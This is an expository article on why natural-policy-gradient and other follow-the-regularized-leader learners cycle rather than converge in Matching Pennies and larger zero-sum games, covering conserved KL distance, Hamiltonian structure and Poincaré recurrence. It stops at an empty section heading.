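# Cycling of policy-gradient learners in zero-sum games, and whether outside incentives can remove it

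## What is Matching Pennies, and how does a policy-gradient agent learn it?

Matching Pennies is a two-player game. Each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails, then both reveal their coins at once. The first player wins a point from the second if the coins match, and loses a point to the second if they differ. The game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is always the other's loss. It is about the smallest game in which no pair of fixed choices is stable, which makes it a convenient test for learning algorithms. Policy gradient methods, which train an agent by adjusting its behaviour in small steps towards whatever earns more, do badly on it. *EMAgnet* (2026), a paper on self-play in large games, notes that two such learners can cycle or diverge when they train against each other in a zero-sum game.

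### The game and its equilibrium

Call the players row and column, and let row be the one who wins on a match. Each cell gives row's payoff first.

| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Row: tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

In every cell, one player can gain by switching actions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) traces these switches through all four cells. From heads–heads, column gains by switching to tails. Row then gains by switching to tails, column by going back to heads, and row by doing the same, which returns both players to heads–heads. Each switch turns a loss of 1 into a win of 1 for the player who makes it. A learner that can only hold one fixed action at a time will therefore cycle through the four cells for as long as it trains.

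So the players have to randomise. Let x be the probability that row plays heads and y the probability that column does. Game theorists call such a probability rule a mixed strategy; reinforcement-learning researchers call it a policy, and the two words mean the same thing here. Against a column player who uses y, heads earns row y − (1 − y) = 2y − 1 on average, and tails earns 1 − 2y. Weighting these by x and 1 − x gives row's expected payoff:

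u = (2x − 1)(2y − 1)

Column's expected payoff is −u.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. The only one in Matching Pennies is for both players to play heads half the time. If y were above ½, row's only best reply would be to always play heads, and column's only best reply to that would be to always play tails, so y would be 0, which is a contradiction. A y below ½ fails in the same way, so y = ½, and the same argument for row gives x = ½. Each player's expected payoff at the equilibrium is 0. Game theorists call this the value of the game, and either player can guarantee it on average by tossing a fair coin, whatever the other does.

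At this equilibrium, each player is indifferent between its strategies. When column plays heads and tails with equal probability, every strategy gives row an expected payoff of 0, so always playing heads is as good a reply as flipping a fair coin. Row's randomising doesn't raise its own payoff and only prevents column from exploiting it. Because a learner adjusts its strategy using only its own payoff, nothing pulls row back to one half while column stays there.

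### How far from equilibrium?

When x = 0.8 and y = 0.5, the expected payoff is 0.6 × 0 = 0 for both players, the same as at equilibrium. But these strategies are not an equilibrium, because Column could win 0.6 per round on average by always playing tails. The players' scores alone therefore can't show whether they have reached equilibrium.

The duality gap picks this up. It is the total that the two players could gain if each switched to a best response against the other's current strategy. Row's best response earns |2y − 1|, so row stands to gain |2y − 1| − u. Column's best response earns |2x − 1|, and since column currently gets −u, column stands to gain |2x − 1| + u. Add the two and u cancels:

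duality gap = |2x − 1| + |2y − 1|

Both terms are non-negative, so the gap is zero only when x = y = ½, which proves again that the equilibrium is unique. At (0.8, 0.5) the gap is 0.6, all of which is what column could gain by changing strategy. Any pair of fixed actions has a gap of 2, the maximum. The measure works for every zero-sum matrix game, and with payoffs between −1 and 1 it lies between 0 and 2. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) notes that if the gap is at most ε, neither player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. Papers on multiagent learning often call the same sum NashConv.

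### From policy gradient to natural policy gradient

A policy-gradient learner stores its policy as adjustable numbers called parameters. It computes how its expected payoff would change if it moved each parameter slightly, then takes a small step in a direction that increases the payoff. We assume for now that it computes these changes exactly, with no noise from sampled play.

For a choice among a few actions the usual parameters are softmax parameters, one number θ per action, with

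probability of heads = exp(θ_H) / (exp(θ_H) + exp(θ_T)).

The parameters can be any real numbers, and the probabilities are still positive and sum to one. The policy depends only on the difference between the two parameters, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it. A policy that plays heads with probability 0.8 corresponds to θ_H − θ_T = ln 4, about 1.39.

In softmax parameters, the slope of the expected payoff with respect to an action's θ is that action's probability times its advantage, which is the action's expected payoff minus the player's current average payoff. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) derives the general version for problems with many states. For row, heads has advantage 2(1 − x)(2y − 1) and tails has −2x(2y − 1). For column, heads has −2(1 − y)(2x − 1) and tails has 2y(2x − 1). The probability factor slows the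 plain method down when an action that the learner has nearly abandoned becomes the better one, as *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) showed on a version of Matching Pennies.

The natural gradient removes that factor. As Kakade explains in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, the steepest uphill direction depends on how the length of a step is measured. With the plain gradient, length is measured in the parameters themselves, so rescaling a parameter changes the learning path for the same policy. Kakade instead measures how far the step moves the action probabilities, using the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive a probability distribution is to its parameters. In a two-state problem where the plain gradient stalled on a plateau, the natural gradient cut the time to the optimal policy by a factor of about ten million.

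*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) gives, in a remark, a simple form of the natural gradient for softmax policies. If w is the vector of action probabilities and r is the vector of payoffs the actions would earn, then the Fisher matrix is F = diag(w) − wwᵀ and the plain gradient is F r. The natural gradient multiplies the plain gradient by the inverse of F, which leaves r. F has no true inverse, because adding the same constant to every θ doesn't change the policy, so the answer is r up to such a constant. We can therefore subtract the average payoff from r, which gives the vector of advantages. Each θ then moves by the learning rate η times the advantage of its action.

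In terms of probabilities, this is the natural policy gradient (NPG) update:

new probability of a = (old probability of a) × exp(η × advantage of a) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all actions, so that the new probabilities add to one. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this is identical to multiplicative weights, an older algorithm from online learning. The identity holds for each player separately when several learners share a game, as *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) sets out.

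Under this rule, an action that starts with positive probability keeps positive probability after any finite number of steps, so the learner never plays one action with certainty. As η grows without limit, the update approaches a jump to the best reply, which in Matching Pennies again produces the cycle through the four cells. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) states both properties for a learner that starts with equal probabilities for all actions. In Matching Pennies, the probabilities would never change from that start, because half and half is already the equilibrium and all advantages are zero.

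### One step by hand

Start instead from (0.8, 0.5) with η = 0.1. Both players update at the same moment, each against the other's old strategy.

| | Old probability | Payoff of the action | Advantage | exp(0.1 × advantage) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row, heads | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Row, tails | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Column, heads | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.9418 | 0.4700 |
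| Column, tails | 0.5 | +0.6 | +0.6 | 1.0618 | 0.5300 |

The column player's numerators are 0.5 × 0.9418 = 0.4709 and 0.5 × 1.0618 = 0.5309. They sum to Z = 1.0018, and dividing each by Z gives the last column of the table. The new pair is (0.8, 0.4700).

Only column moved on this step, although only row was away from its equilibrium strategy. Row stayed put because column's fair coin made heads and tails equally good. Column left its equilibrium strategy to exploit row's bias towards heads, which raised the duality gap from 0.6 to 0.66. On the next step row has a reason to play fewer heads, and the pair becomes (0.7981, 0.4403), with a gap of about 0.72. Both players have followed their own advantage throughout, and from here their strategies continue to circle the equilibrium without closing in on it.

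NPG is a very good optimiser in a fixed environment, so none of this is a defect in how it optimises. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, with exact gradients, it finds a policy within ε of the best in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, where γ is the discount factor on future reward. The bound doesn't grow with the number of states or actions. But the guarantee requires a fixed environment, and, as Garrido-Merchán stresses, treating the other agent as part of the environment is correct only while that agent is frozen. If column is frozen at 0.47, row's NPG does converge, but to playing tails every time, which is far from the equilibrium.

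Learning can still converge when a second agent is also learning. The 2021 result on independent NPG shows this for potential games, where a single function tracks what any player gains by changing strategy. Matching Pennies has no such function, because the function would have to rise at each of the four switches around the payoff table and still end at its starting value.

### Three things "converge" could mean

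The first is last-iterate convergence, which means that the players' current strategies (x, y) approach (½, ½), or equivalently, that their duality gap goes to zero. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (2026) treats this as the strongest of the common measures.

A weaker requirement is that the time average converges, meaning that the average of all values of x so far, paired with the average of all values of y, approaches equilibrium. This can happen even when the strategies themselves do not converge. Garrido-Merchán ran fictitious play, an old learning rule in which each player best-responds to the other's past frequencies. After twenty thousand steps, each player's overall frequency of heads was 0.5025, close to the equilibrium value of 0.5. But at every step each player still chose one action with certainty, and the duality gap was 2.

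Regret concerns one player at a time and makes no mention of equilibrium. After T rounds it is the payoff that the best single action would have earned in hindsight, minus what the player actually earned:

Reg(T) = maxₐ Σₜ uₜ(a) − Σₜ uₜ

where uₜ(a) is what action a would have earned in round t, uₜ is the player's expected payoff in that round, and the sums run from 1 to T. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round, Reg(T)/T, ends up at zero or below. Hennes and colleagues offer a simple case. Row faces an opponent who plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. Heads throughout would earn row −0.2T, and tails throughout 0.2T. A row player who merely breaks even has a regret of 0.2T, or 0.2 per round however long the game lasts, and so fails the test. The NPG rule passes it against any opponent if the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, for instance like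 1/√t.

*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that in a zero-sum game, the duality gap of the averaged strategies equals the sum of the players' regrets divided by the number of rounds, T. If both players have vanishing regret per round, their average play must therefore approach equilibrium. This guarantee does not extend to the last iterate, which is what the agents actually play. Cai and colleagues note that the last iterate fails to converge for a large class of no-regret algorithms.

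### A third party with money

A mediator is a third party that adds payments to the learners' rewards, so they train on the original payoff plus the payment. Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, judge a mediator by the steering gap, which is how far the learners end from the target, and the steering cost, which is the total paid to get them there. In Matching Pennies, the natural target is the equilibrium of half-and-half play, and "converge" here refers to the last iterate. Can a mediator bring two NPG learners to this equilibrium and keep them there, and how much must it pay?

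## Why do two natural policy gradient learners circle the equilibrium?

The NPG step worked by hand moved the players from (0.8, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.47). When the learning rate is small, a long run of such steps stays close to a smooth curve. In Matching Pennies, that curve has an exact formula and is a closed loop around the equilibrium.

### From steps to a smooth path

For small η, the factor exp(η × advantage) in the NPG update is close to 1 + η × advantage. The rescaling factor Z is close to 1, because a player's advantages, weighted by the probabilities, average to zero. One update therefore changes an action's probability by about η × probability × advantage. Let each update take η units of time, divide the change by η, and let η shrink to zero:

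rate of change of an action's probability = probability × advantage

*Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) writes out this limit in a few lines. The result is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In biology, the probability is a type's share of a population and the payoff is its reproductive success, so types that do better than average spread. Even without the limit, the NPG update with η = 1 is a standard discrete-time version of the same dynamics, as Hennes and colleagues point out. The match depends on the natural gradient. Plain policy gradient on softmax parameters gives what *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* calls a "warped" version of the replicator equation.

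Putting in the advantages for Matching Pennies, and writing x′ and y′ for the rates of change, gives

x′ = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

y′ = −2y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

*A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (Engel and Piliouras, 2023) uses the same pair of equations as its main example. At (0.8, 0.5), the equations give x′ = 0 and y′ = −0.3. Over 0.1 units of time, the column player's probability of heads should therefore fall by about 0.03, which matches the hand calculation.

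### The chase, a quarter-turn at a time

The sign of x′ depends only on whether column favours heads or tails, and the sign of y′ only on which side row favours. Neither player therefore changes direction within any of the four quarters formed by dividing the square of possible strategies along the lines x = ½ and y = ½.

If the learners start at (0.8, 0.5), row plays heads too often. Column wins on a mismatch, so it shifts towards tails. Once column favours tails, row loses more often than it wins when it plays heads, so row also shifts towards tails. Column keeps shifting towards tails as long as row still favours heads.

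When row reaches x = ½, column is playing tails most of the time, so tails is much better for row, and row keeps moving past ½. Both players now favour tails, which suits row, so column turns back towards heads.

When column returns to y = ½, row strongly favours tails. Column then moves on to favour heads, which wins against row's tails, so row begins to shift back towards heads. In the last quarter of the cycle, both players favour heads. Row is winning again, so column shifts towards tails until the players are back where they began.

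In every quarter of the cycle, the losing player moves towards one half and the winning player moves away from it. Each player reaches one half when the other is furthest from it, which is also when its own incentive to keep moving is strongest.

This explains why the players turn around the equilibrium, but they could also do so while spiraling inward. To rule that out, we need a quantity that stays constant along the path.

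### Log-odds

The equations become simpler if we replace each probability by its log-odds:

p = ln(x / (1 − x)), q = ln(y / (1 − y))

For a softmax policy, the log-odds of heads are the difference θ_H − θ_T between the two parameters. They are 0 for a fair coin and go to plus or minus infinity as the policy approaches certainty. Each NPG update changes row's log-odds, p, by the learning rate times how much more heads would earn row than tails. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) can write the update with either advantages or plain action values because the player's average payoff cancels out of the difference. Row's log-odds are therefore their starting value plus a running total of how much better heads has done than tails, scaled by the learning rate.

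For row that gap is 2(2y − 1), and for column it is −2(2x − 1). Since 2y − 1 = tanh(q/2), where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through 0, the small-step limit is

p′ = 2 tanh(q/2)

q′ = −2 tanh(p/2)

*Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré, 2026) derives the corresponding equations for every two-player, two-action game. In each game, a player's log-odds change at a rate that depends only on the opponent's strategy.

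### The distance to equilibrium never changes

Consider the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y). It is largest at the equilibrium, where it equals 1/16, and it falls to zero at the edges of the square. To see how it changes over time, take the logarithm and treat each player's part separately. For row,

d/dt ln[x(1 − x)] = x′(1 − 2x) / (x(1 − x)) = −2(2x − 1)(2y − 1) = −2u

where u is row's expected payoff. The same calculation for column gives +2u. The two rates sum to zero at every moment, so the logarithm of the product is constant and so is the product.

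This is the same as saying that the players stay at a constant distance from equilibrium, if we measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence from a strategy s to a strategy r is the sum over actions of s(a) ln(s(a)/r(a)). It is zero only when the two strategies are equal. From a fair coin to row's strategy it comes to

½ ln(½ / x) + ½ ln(½ / (1 − x)) = −½ ln[4x(1 − x)]

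Adding column's term gives the KL distance to equilibrium:

D = −½ ln[16 x(1 − x)y(1 − y)]

D depends only on the product, so it never changes either. If D starts above zero, it can't reach zero, so the players can't converge to the equilibrium.

Row's share of D grows at the rate u, and column's at the rate −u, so the winning player moves away from the fair coin at a rate equal to its winnings and the loser moves back towards it at the same rate. *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) gives the general reason. A player's distance from equilibrium changes at a rate equal to its current payoff minus what its equilibrium strategy would earn against the same opponent. In Matching Pennies, a fair coin earns 0 against any strategy, so each player's distance changes at a rate equal to its current payoff. The game is zero-sum, so the two payoffs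 cancel and D stays constant.

### Energy without friction

In physics, quantities that stay constant in this way are familiar as energy. A mechanical system is Hamiltonian if a single energy function H of position and momentum generates the whole motion. The rate of change of position is the slope of H with respect to momentum, and the rate of change of momentum is minus the slope of H with respect to position. For our learners, let p be the position, q the momentum, and

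H = 4 ln cosh(p/2) + 4 ln cosh(q/2)

The partial derivative of H with respect to q is 2 tanh(q/2), which equals p′, and the partial derivative with respect to p is 2 tanh(p/2), which equals −q′. Since 4x(1 − x) = 1/cosh²(p/2), H is four times the KL distance D.

*Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) compares learning in Matching Pennies to the motion of a weight on a spring. One player's strategy corresponds to the weight's position and the other's to its momentum. The energy is all stored in the spring at either end of the swing, and all in the weight's motion as it passes through the middle at top speed. Similarly, the row player's strategy is furthest from one half when the column player's is passing through it. The paper's comparison uses gradient-descent learners, for which the conserved quantity is squared distance from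 equilibrium and the loops are circles. For NPG, H is close to (p² + q²)/2 when p and q are small, which is the energy of a unit mass on a spring of unit stiffness.

A real spring comes to rest because friction removes its energy. Friction here would be a term in p′ that pushes p back towards zero, but p′ contains no p. *The Hamiltonian of Poly-matrix Zero-sum Games* (Ota and Fujimoto, 2025) shows that a term that steadily reduces the distance does bring such learners to equilibrium, but it changes the learning rule.

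### A patch of starting points cannot collapse

In Matching Pennies, the constant distance is enough to prove that the players cycle. The strategies at any given value of D above zero form a single closed curve around the equilibrium, and no point on it is a rest point, so the players must travel all the way round and return. In games with more actions, the strategies at a given distance form a higher-dimensional surface, so constant distance alone doesn't force the players to return. Proving that they keep returning requires a second fact.

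When p and q are plotted in log-odds, a patch of starting points keeps its area as the two players learn. In these coordinates, each player's speed depends only on the opponent's strategy. The equation for p therefore moves all points with the same q sideways by the same amount. This skews the patch without changing its area, like sliding the cards in a deck. The equation for q does the same vertically to points with the same p.

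The flow expands area at the rate ∂p′/∂p + ∂q′/∂q, and both terms are zero. By Liouville's formula, a patch of starting points therefore keeps its area, however much the flow stretches it. Mertikopoulos and colleagues call this property incompressibility. It means an interior equilibrium cannot attract everything around it, because a patch there would shrink towards a single point and lose its area.

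The calculation does not use the payoffs, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that this expansion rate is zero for every two-action game. Under these dynamics, therefore, no such game has an interior equilibrium that attracts nearby play.

A flow can preserve area without cycling. If each player has one action that is always better than the other, p and q both go to infinity. A patch of starting points keeps its area as it moves away, while the probabilities converge to a corner of the square. This can't happen in Matching Pennies, because the distance D is constant and would grow without limit if p or q did. Mertikopoulos and colleagues combine area preservation with the constant distance using Poincaré's recurrence theorem: if a flow preserves volume and keeps every path within bounds, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its start, infinitely often. They use the theorem to extend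 the result to larger zero-sum games and a wider family of learning rules.

### The orbit from (0.8, 0.5)

At the start of the running example, the product is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.04, and D is −½ ln 0.64 ≈ 0.223. Whenever x is one half, y(1 − y) must equal 0.16, so y is 0.2 or 0.8. The table shows one lap, with a point at every eighth.

| Time | x | y | Row's payoff | Duality gap | Row's share of D | Column's share of D |
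|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.223 | 0 |
| 0.88 | 0.724 | 0.276 | −0.2 | 0.894 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| 1.75 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.223 |
| 2.63 | 0.276 | 0.276 | +0.2 | 0.894 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| 3.50 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.223 | 0 |
| 4.38 | 0.276 | 0.724 | −0.2 | 0.894 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| 5.25 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.223 |
| 6.13 | 0.724 | 0.724 | +0.2 | 0.894 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
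| 7.00 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.223 | 0 |

The duality gap swings between 0.6 and 0.894 while D stays fixed, so a fall in the gap over a short stretch of training doesn't show that these learners are converging. Row's payoff stays between −0.2 and 0.2, but Garrido-Merchán warns that cycling policies can produce a flat return curve that looks like convergence.

With η = 0.1, a lap of 7.0 time units takes about 70 updates. Real updates don't follow the loop exactly. The first one lowers the product from 0.04 to about 0.0399, which puts the learners slightly further from equilibrium, and such errors build up over many laps.

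A nearby starting point has its own loop, slightly larger or smaller. The orbits therefore differ from a limit cycle, which is a single loop that nearby paths approach. If a disturbance moves the players to another loop, they stay on it.

### How long a lap takes

Close to the equilibrium, the equations reduce to x′ ≈ y − ½ and y′ ≈ −(x − ½). These describe uniform motion around a circle, so every small orbit takes the same time, 2π ≈ 6.28 units. *Notes on two elementary evolutionary games* (2010) finds the small-orbit period in the same way for a family of two-action replicator systems, and shows that every interior starting point in these systems lies on a closed orbit.

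Larger orbits take longer. Let a = 2x − 1, and let k be the largest value that a reaches on the loop. Because the product is constant, a determines y up to a choice of side, and the equation for x becomes

a′ = ±√((1 − a²)(k² − a²))

Integrating from a = 0 to a = k gives the time for a quarter of a lap. The answer is K(k), the complete elliptic integral of the first kind, which also gives the period of a pendulum with wide swings:

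K(k) = ∫ dζ / √(1 − k² sin² ζ), with ζ running from 0 to π/2

A full lap takes time 4K(k). *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) solves an oscillator that follows the same loops, with time rescaled by a constant on each loop, and its solution also uses elliptic functions.

| Row's starting probability of heads (column at 0.5) | k | Time for one lap |
|---|---|---|
| just above 0.5 | near 0 | 6.28 |
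| 0.8 | 0.6 | 7.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 12.1 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 16.6 |

Wider orbits take longer because the log-odds p and q can each change by at most 2 per unit of time, since tanh never exceeds 1, while the orbits can be arbitrarily large. In probabilities, a wide orbit stays close to the sides of the square and spends a long time near the corners, where both players are almost certain of their actions and change their policies slowly. It visits the corners in the same order as the best-reply cycle through the four cells of the payoff table. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose using the period as a behavioural test. In their alternative model, where learners add up logarithms of the opponent's probabilities, every orbit of Matching Pennies, wide or narrow, takes equally long.

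### What the argument relies on

The constant distance depends on the equilibrium being interior, meaning that it gives every action positive probability. Engel and Piliouras add a third action for row to Matching Pennies. It loses 2 whatever column does, so row's equilibrium strategy never uses it. While row plays this action with probability z, the KL distance to equilibrium falls at the rate 2z. As row abandons the action, this rate approaches zero, and the players converge to a loop in ordinary Matching Pennies rather than to the equilibrium.

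The paths are loops because the players' payoffs are opposed. Suppose column also wins on a match. Its equation becomes q′ = +2 tanh(p/2), and the flow still preserves area, but now the difference between the two players' distances is constant instead of their sum, and the curves along which it is constant are open. From (0.8, 0.5), column moves towards heads, row follows, and both end up playing heads all the time. The payoffs don't have to be exactly opposite to produce loops, though. If column plays for double stakes, the right side of its equation doubles, but the sum of the distances is still constant if we count row's distance twice, so the paths are still loops.

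The learners must also ignore each other's learning. In independent NPG, as *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* defines it, each agent averages its advantage over the policies that the others hold at that moment. It takes no account of where those policies are heading. Suppose instead that row responds to where column will be a short time τ later, at about y + τy′. Row's equation becomes

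p′ = 2(2y − 1) − 8τ y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

The new term is negative when row plays too many heads and positive when it plays too few, so it pushes row back toward one half. The distance D now falls at the rate 4τ y(1 − y)(2x − 1)², which is zero only when row is at one half. Unless column is also at one half, row passes through that point without stopping, so D keeps falling and the players spiral inward instead of looping, even though column learns as before.

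## Where was the cycling first found, and how general is it?

The cycling first appeared in biology, in models of animal contests from the late 1970s and early 1980s. Learning theorists later showed that it occurs under a family of learning rules and in zero-sum games much larger than Matching Pennies.

### From animal contests to learning

In 1973, Maynard Smith and Price defined an evolutionarily stable state as a population's mix of strategies that outperforms any small group of invaders with a different mix. The definition doesn't describe how a population with some other mix changes over time. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, added an equation for that change. They assumed that the number of animals using a strategy grows exponentially at a rate equal to the strategy's payoff. The total population then grows at a rate equal to the average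 payoff, so the logarithm of the strategy's share changes at a rate equal to the strategy's payoff minus the average. This is the replicator equation. Taylor and Jonker noted that shares could also change because individuals switch to strategies that are doing well, so the equation allowed for learning from the start.

They also came close to finding the cycling itself. In one of their three-strategy games, the eigenvalues at the equilibrium are −ε/3 ± i/√3, where ε is a number in the payoff table. The real part gives the rate at which the population approaches the equilibrium, and the imaginary part gives the rate at which it circles. As ε shrinks to zero, the inward pull disappears and the paths become almost closed orbits.

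In that model, one population plays against itself. Matching Pennies has two players in different roles, so it needs two populations. Hofbauer (1996), in *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games*, credits the two-population equation to Schuster and Sigmund, who applied it to Dawkins' battle of the sexes. In this contest over the cost of raising offspring, males are either faithful or philandering, and females either insist on a long courtship or don't. Let x and y now be the shares of one strategy among males and among females. With positive constants a, b, c and d taken from the payoffs, the equations are

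x′ = x(1 − x)(a − (a + b)y)

y′ = y(1 − y)(−c + (c + d)x)

and the quantity c ln x + d ln(1 − x) + a ln y + b ln(1 − y) never changes. The populations circle an equilibrium at x = c/(c + d), y = a/(a + b), which can lie anywhere inside the square. If all four constants equal 2 and we swap the names of one player's actions, these are the Matching Pennies equations from the last section.

Hofbauer credits Akin with discovering that the two-population equation preserves volume for any number of strategies. Akin and Losert (1984), in *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-sum games*, were the first to notice that the equation is Hamiltonian for zero-sum games within a single population. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also credit them with the result that the sum of KL divergences is constant. Hofbauer derived these results more simply by replacing the shares with logarithms of their ratios. The equations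 then take the form u′ = f(v), v′ = g(u), so each population's rate of change depends only on the other population. This extends the card-deck argument from two actions to any number.

Hofbauer also showed that preserving volume isn't enough to keep play near an equilibrium. When each population has three strategies and the game is not a rescaled zero-sum game, an equilibrium can look like a centre of pure rotation in the linearised equations but is in general unstable. Some paths spiral in along one surface while others spiral out along another, and the volume stays the same. This can't happen in a zero-sum game, because the distance to equilibrium stays constant.

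Börgers and Sarin (1997) connected the equation to reinforcement learning. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, this paper and later work by Sato and Crutchfield showed that the same coupled equations describe independent agents who learn by trial and error, so the biologists' orbits also apply to learning. Piliouras and Shamma (2014) then applied Poincaré recurrence to these learning dynamics, and Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved it for a much larger set of learning rules.

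### A theorem for a family of learning rules

The family is follow the regularized leader (FTRL). Each player keeps a score for every action, which is the total payoff the action would have earned so far, plus a starting value. Write S for a player's list of scores and σ for a mixed strategy, so that S·σ is the average score under σ. At each moment the player uses

σ = the strategy that maximises S·σ − h(σ)

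where h, the regularizer, is a strictly convex penalty that stops the player from jumping straight to the action with the highest score. If h is the sum of σ(a) ln σ(a) over the actions, the maximising strategy is the softmax of the scores, and the player follows the replicator equation. If h is half the sum of the squared probabilities, the player uses the valid strategy closest to the list of scores. That second rule can drop an action completely and later take it up again, which the softmax rule never does.

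The theorem covers two players who follow FTRL in continuous time in a zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium. For almost every starting point, their strategies keep returning arbitrarily close to where they started. The proof relies on a quantity that stays constant and a volume that the motion preserves.

Let h*(S) be the largest value of S·σ − h(σ), which is the value the player attains with its chosen strategy. Let σ* be the player's equilibrium strategy. The constant quantity is

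G = sum over players of [h*(S) − S·σ*]

Because the player is always at the maximum, a small change in its strategy has no first-order effect on h*(S), which therefore changes only through the scores and rises at a rate equal to the player's current payoff. The term S·σ* rises at the payoff σ* would earn against the same opponent. Each player's part of G therefore changes at a rate equal to its current payoff minus its equilibrium strategy's payoff, as the KL distance does for NPG. When the two parts are added, the current payoffs cancel because the game is zero-sum. The equilibrium payoffs also cancel, because at an interior equilibrium each player's equilibrium strategy earns exactly that player's value of the game against any opponent, and the two players' values sum to zero. G is therefore constant. For the softmax rule, G plus a fixed number is the KL distance to equilibrium.

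The volume argument uses payoff space, where the coordinates are scores instead of probabilities. Adding the same amount to all of a player's scores changes neither its strategy nor G, so the raw scores could drift to infinity without affecting play. Mertikopoulos and colleagues remove this drift by choosing one benchmark action for each player and subtracting its score from the others. These differences change at rates that depend only on the opponent's strategy, so the flow preserves their volume, as it preserves area in log-odds.

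G grows without limit if any score difference does, so since G is constant, the differences stay bounded. The dynamics also preserve volume, so by Poincaré's recurrence theorem, almost every path of score differences keeps returning close to its start. The strategies are a continuous function of the differences, so they return too.

These learners still meet the usual standard of low average regret. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that, after time t, an FTRL player's average regret is at most (max h − min h)/t, whatever its opponents do. For the softmax rule with two actions, this bound is about 0.69/t.

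### How far the theorem reaches

The two players don't need to use the same regularizer. The table shows the running example started from (0.8, 0.5) under three combinations of regularizers, with the penalties defined above.

| Row's rule | Column's rule | What stays constant | Range of x | Range of y | Time for one lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Softmax | x(1 − x)y(1 − y) | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 7.0 |
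| Squares | Squares | (x − ½)² + (y − ½)² | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Softmax | Squares | (2y − 1)² − 2 ln[4x(1 − x)] | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.03 to 0.97 | 4.7 |

The lap times depend on how heavily each rule weights its penalty, so we can't use them to rank the rules. The shapes are more informative. Two players with squared penalties trace an exact circle. When only the column player switches to squared penalties, the row player's range stays the same, but the column player swings almost all the way from one pure action to the other. In all three cases the learners return to where they started.

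The theorem also holds if we multiply either player's payoffs by a positive number and add any constant, even if the numbers differ between players. The paths change shape but are still recurrent. The theorem therefore covers all strictly competitive games, which are zero-sum games up to such a rescaling.

The cycling also occurs in networks of players. In a zero-sum polymatrix game, each player plays a separate two-player zero-sum game with each neighbour and must use the same strategy in all of them. If the network has an interior equilibrium, almost every path is recurrent. Mertikopoulos and colleagues simulated a three-player version of Matching Pennies, in which the learners circle a line of equilibria. Bailey and Piliouras showed that the learning dynamics in such networks are Hamiltonian whatever the network's size or structure, even when the agents use different FTRL rules.

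If a two-player game has no interior equilibrium, some actions appear in no equilibrium. G falls as the players abandon those actions and levels off once only the others remain, as in Engel and Piliouras's version of Matching Pennies with an extra losing action. In the long run, play moves within the set of strategies that use only the remaining actions, which is the smallest face of the strategy space that contains all the equilibria. The players converge to a point only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure. Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved this part for strongly convex regularizers, which curve upwards at least as fast as some quadratic, and left networks without an interior equilibrium to later work.

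The payoffs must stay the same throughout. Yin, Chen and Sinopoli (2025), in *On Zero-sum Game Representation for Replicator Dynamics*, let the payoffs of a zero-sum population game depend on the population's current mix. They proved that such games can produce every replicator dynamic whose equations are polynomials, including ones that climb to an optimum. In one of their examples with three types, a rarer type takes from a more common one an amount equal to the difference in their shares. Every encounter is zero-sum, yet the three shares converge to one third each. The cycling disappears because the payoffs depend on the players' current behaviour, rather than only on time as in periodic games.

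Small changes to the learning rule can also end the cycling. Maynard Smith proposed a variant of the replicator equation that divides each population's rate of change by its mean payoff plus a constant C. Hofbauer notes that this version contracts volume, and that in constant-sum games the equilibria attract play from everywhere. Matching Pennies shows why. Row's share of the KL distance now grows at u/(C + u) and column's at −u/(C − u), where u is row's payoff and C is above 1. Together they give

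D′ = −2u² / (C² − u²)

so the distance falls whenever anyone is winning. Under this rule a player adapts faster while it is losing than while it is winning. The loser's move towards one half then outweighs the winner's move away from it, and the players spiral inwards.

### Returning without closing the loop

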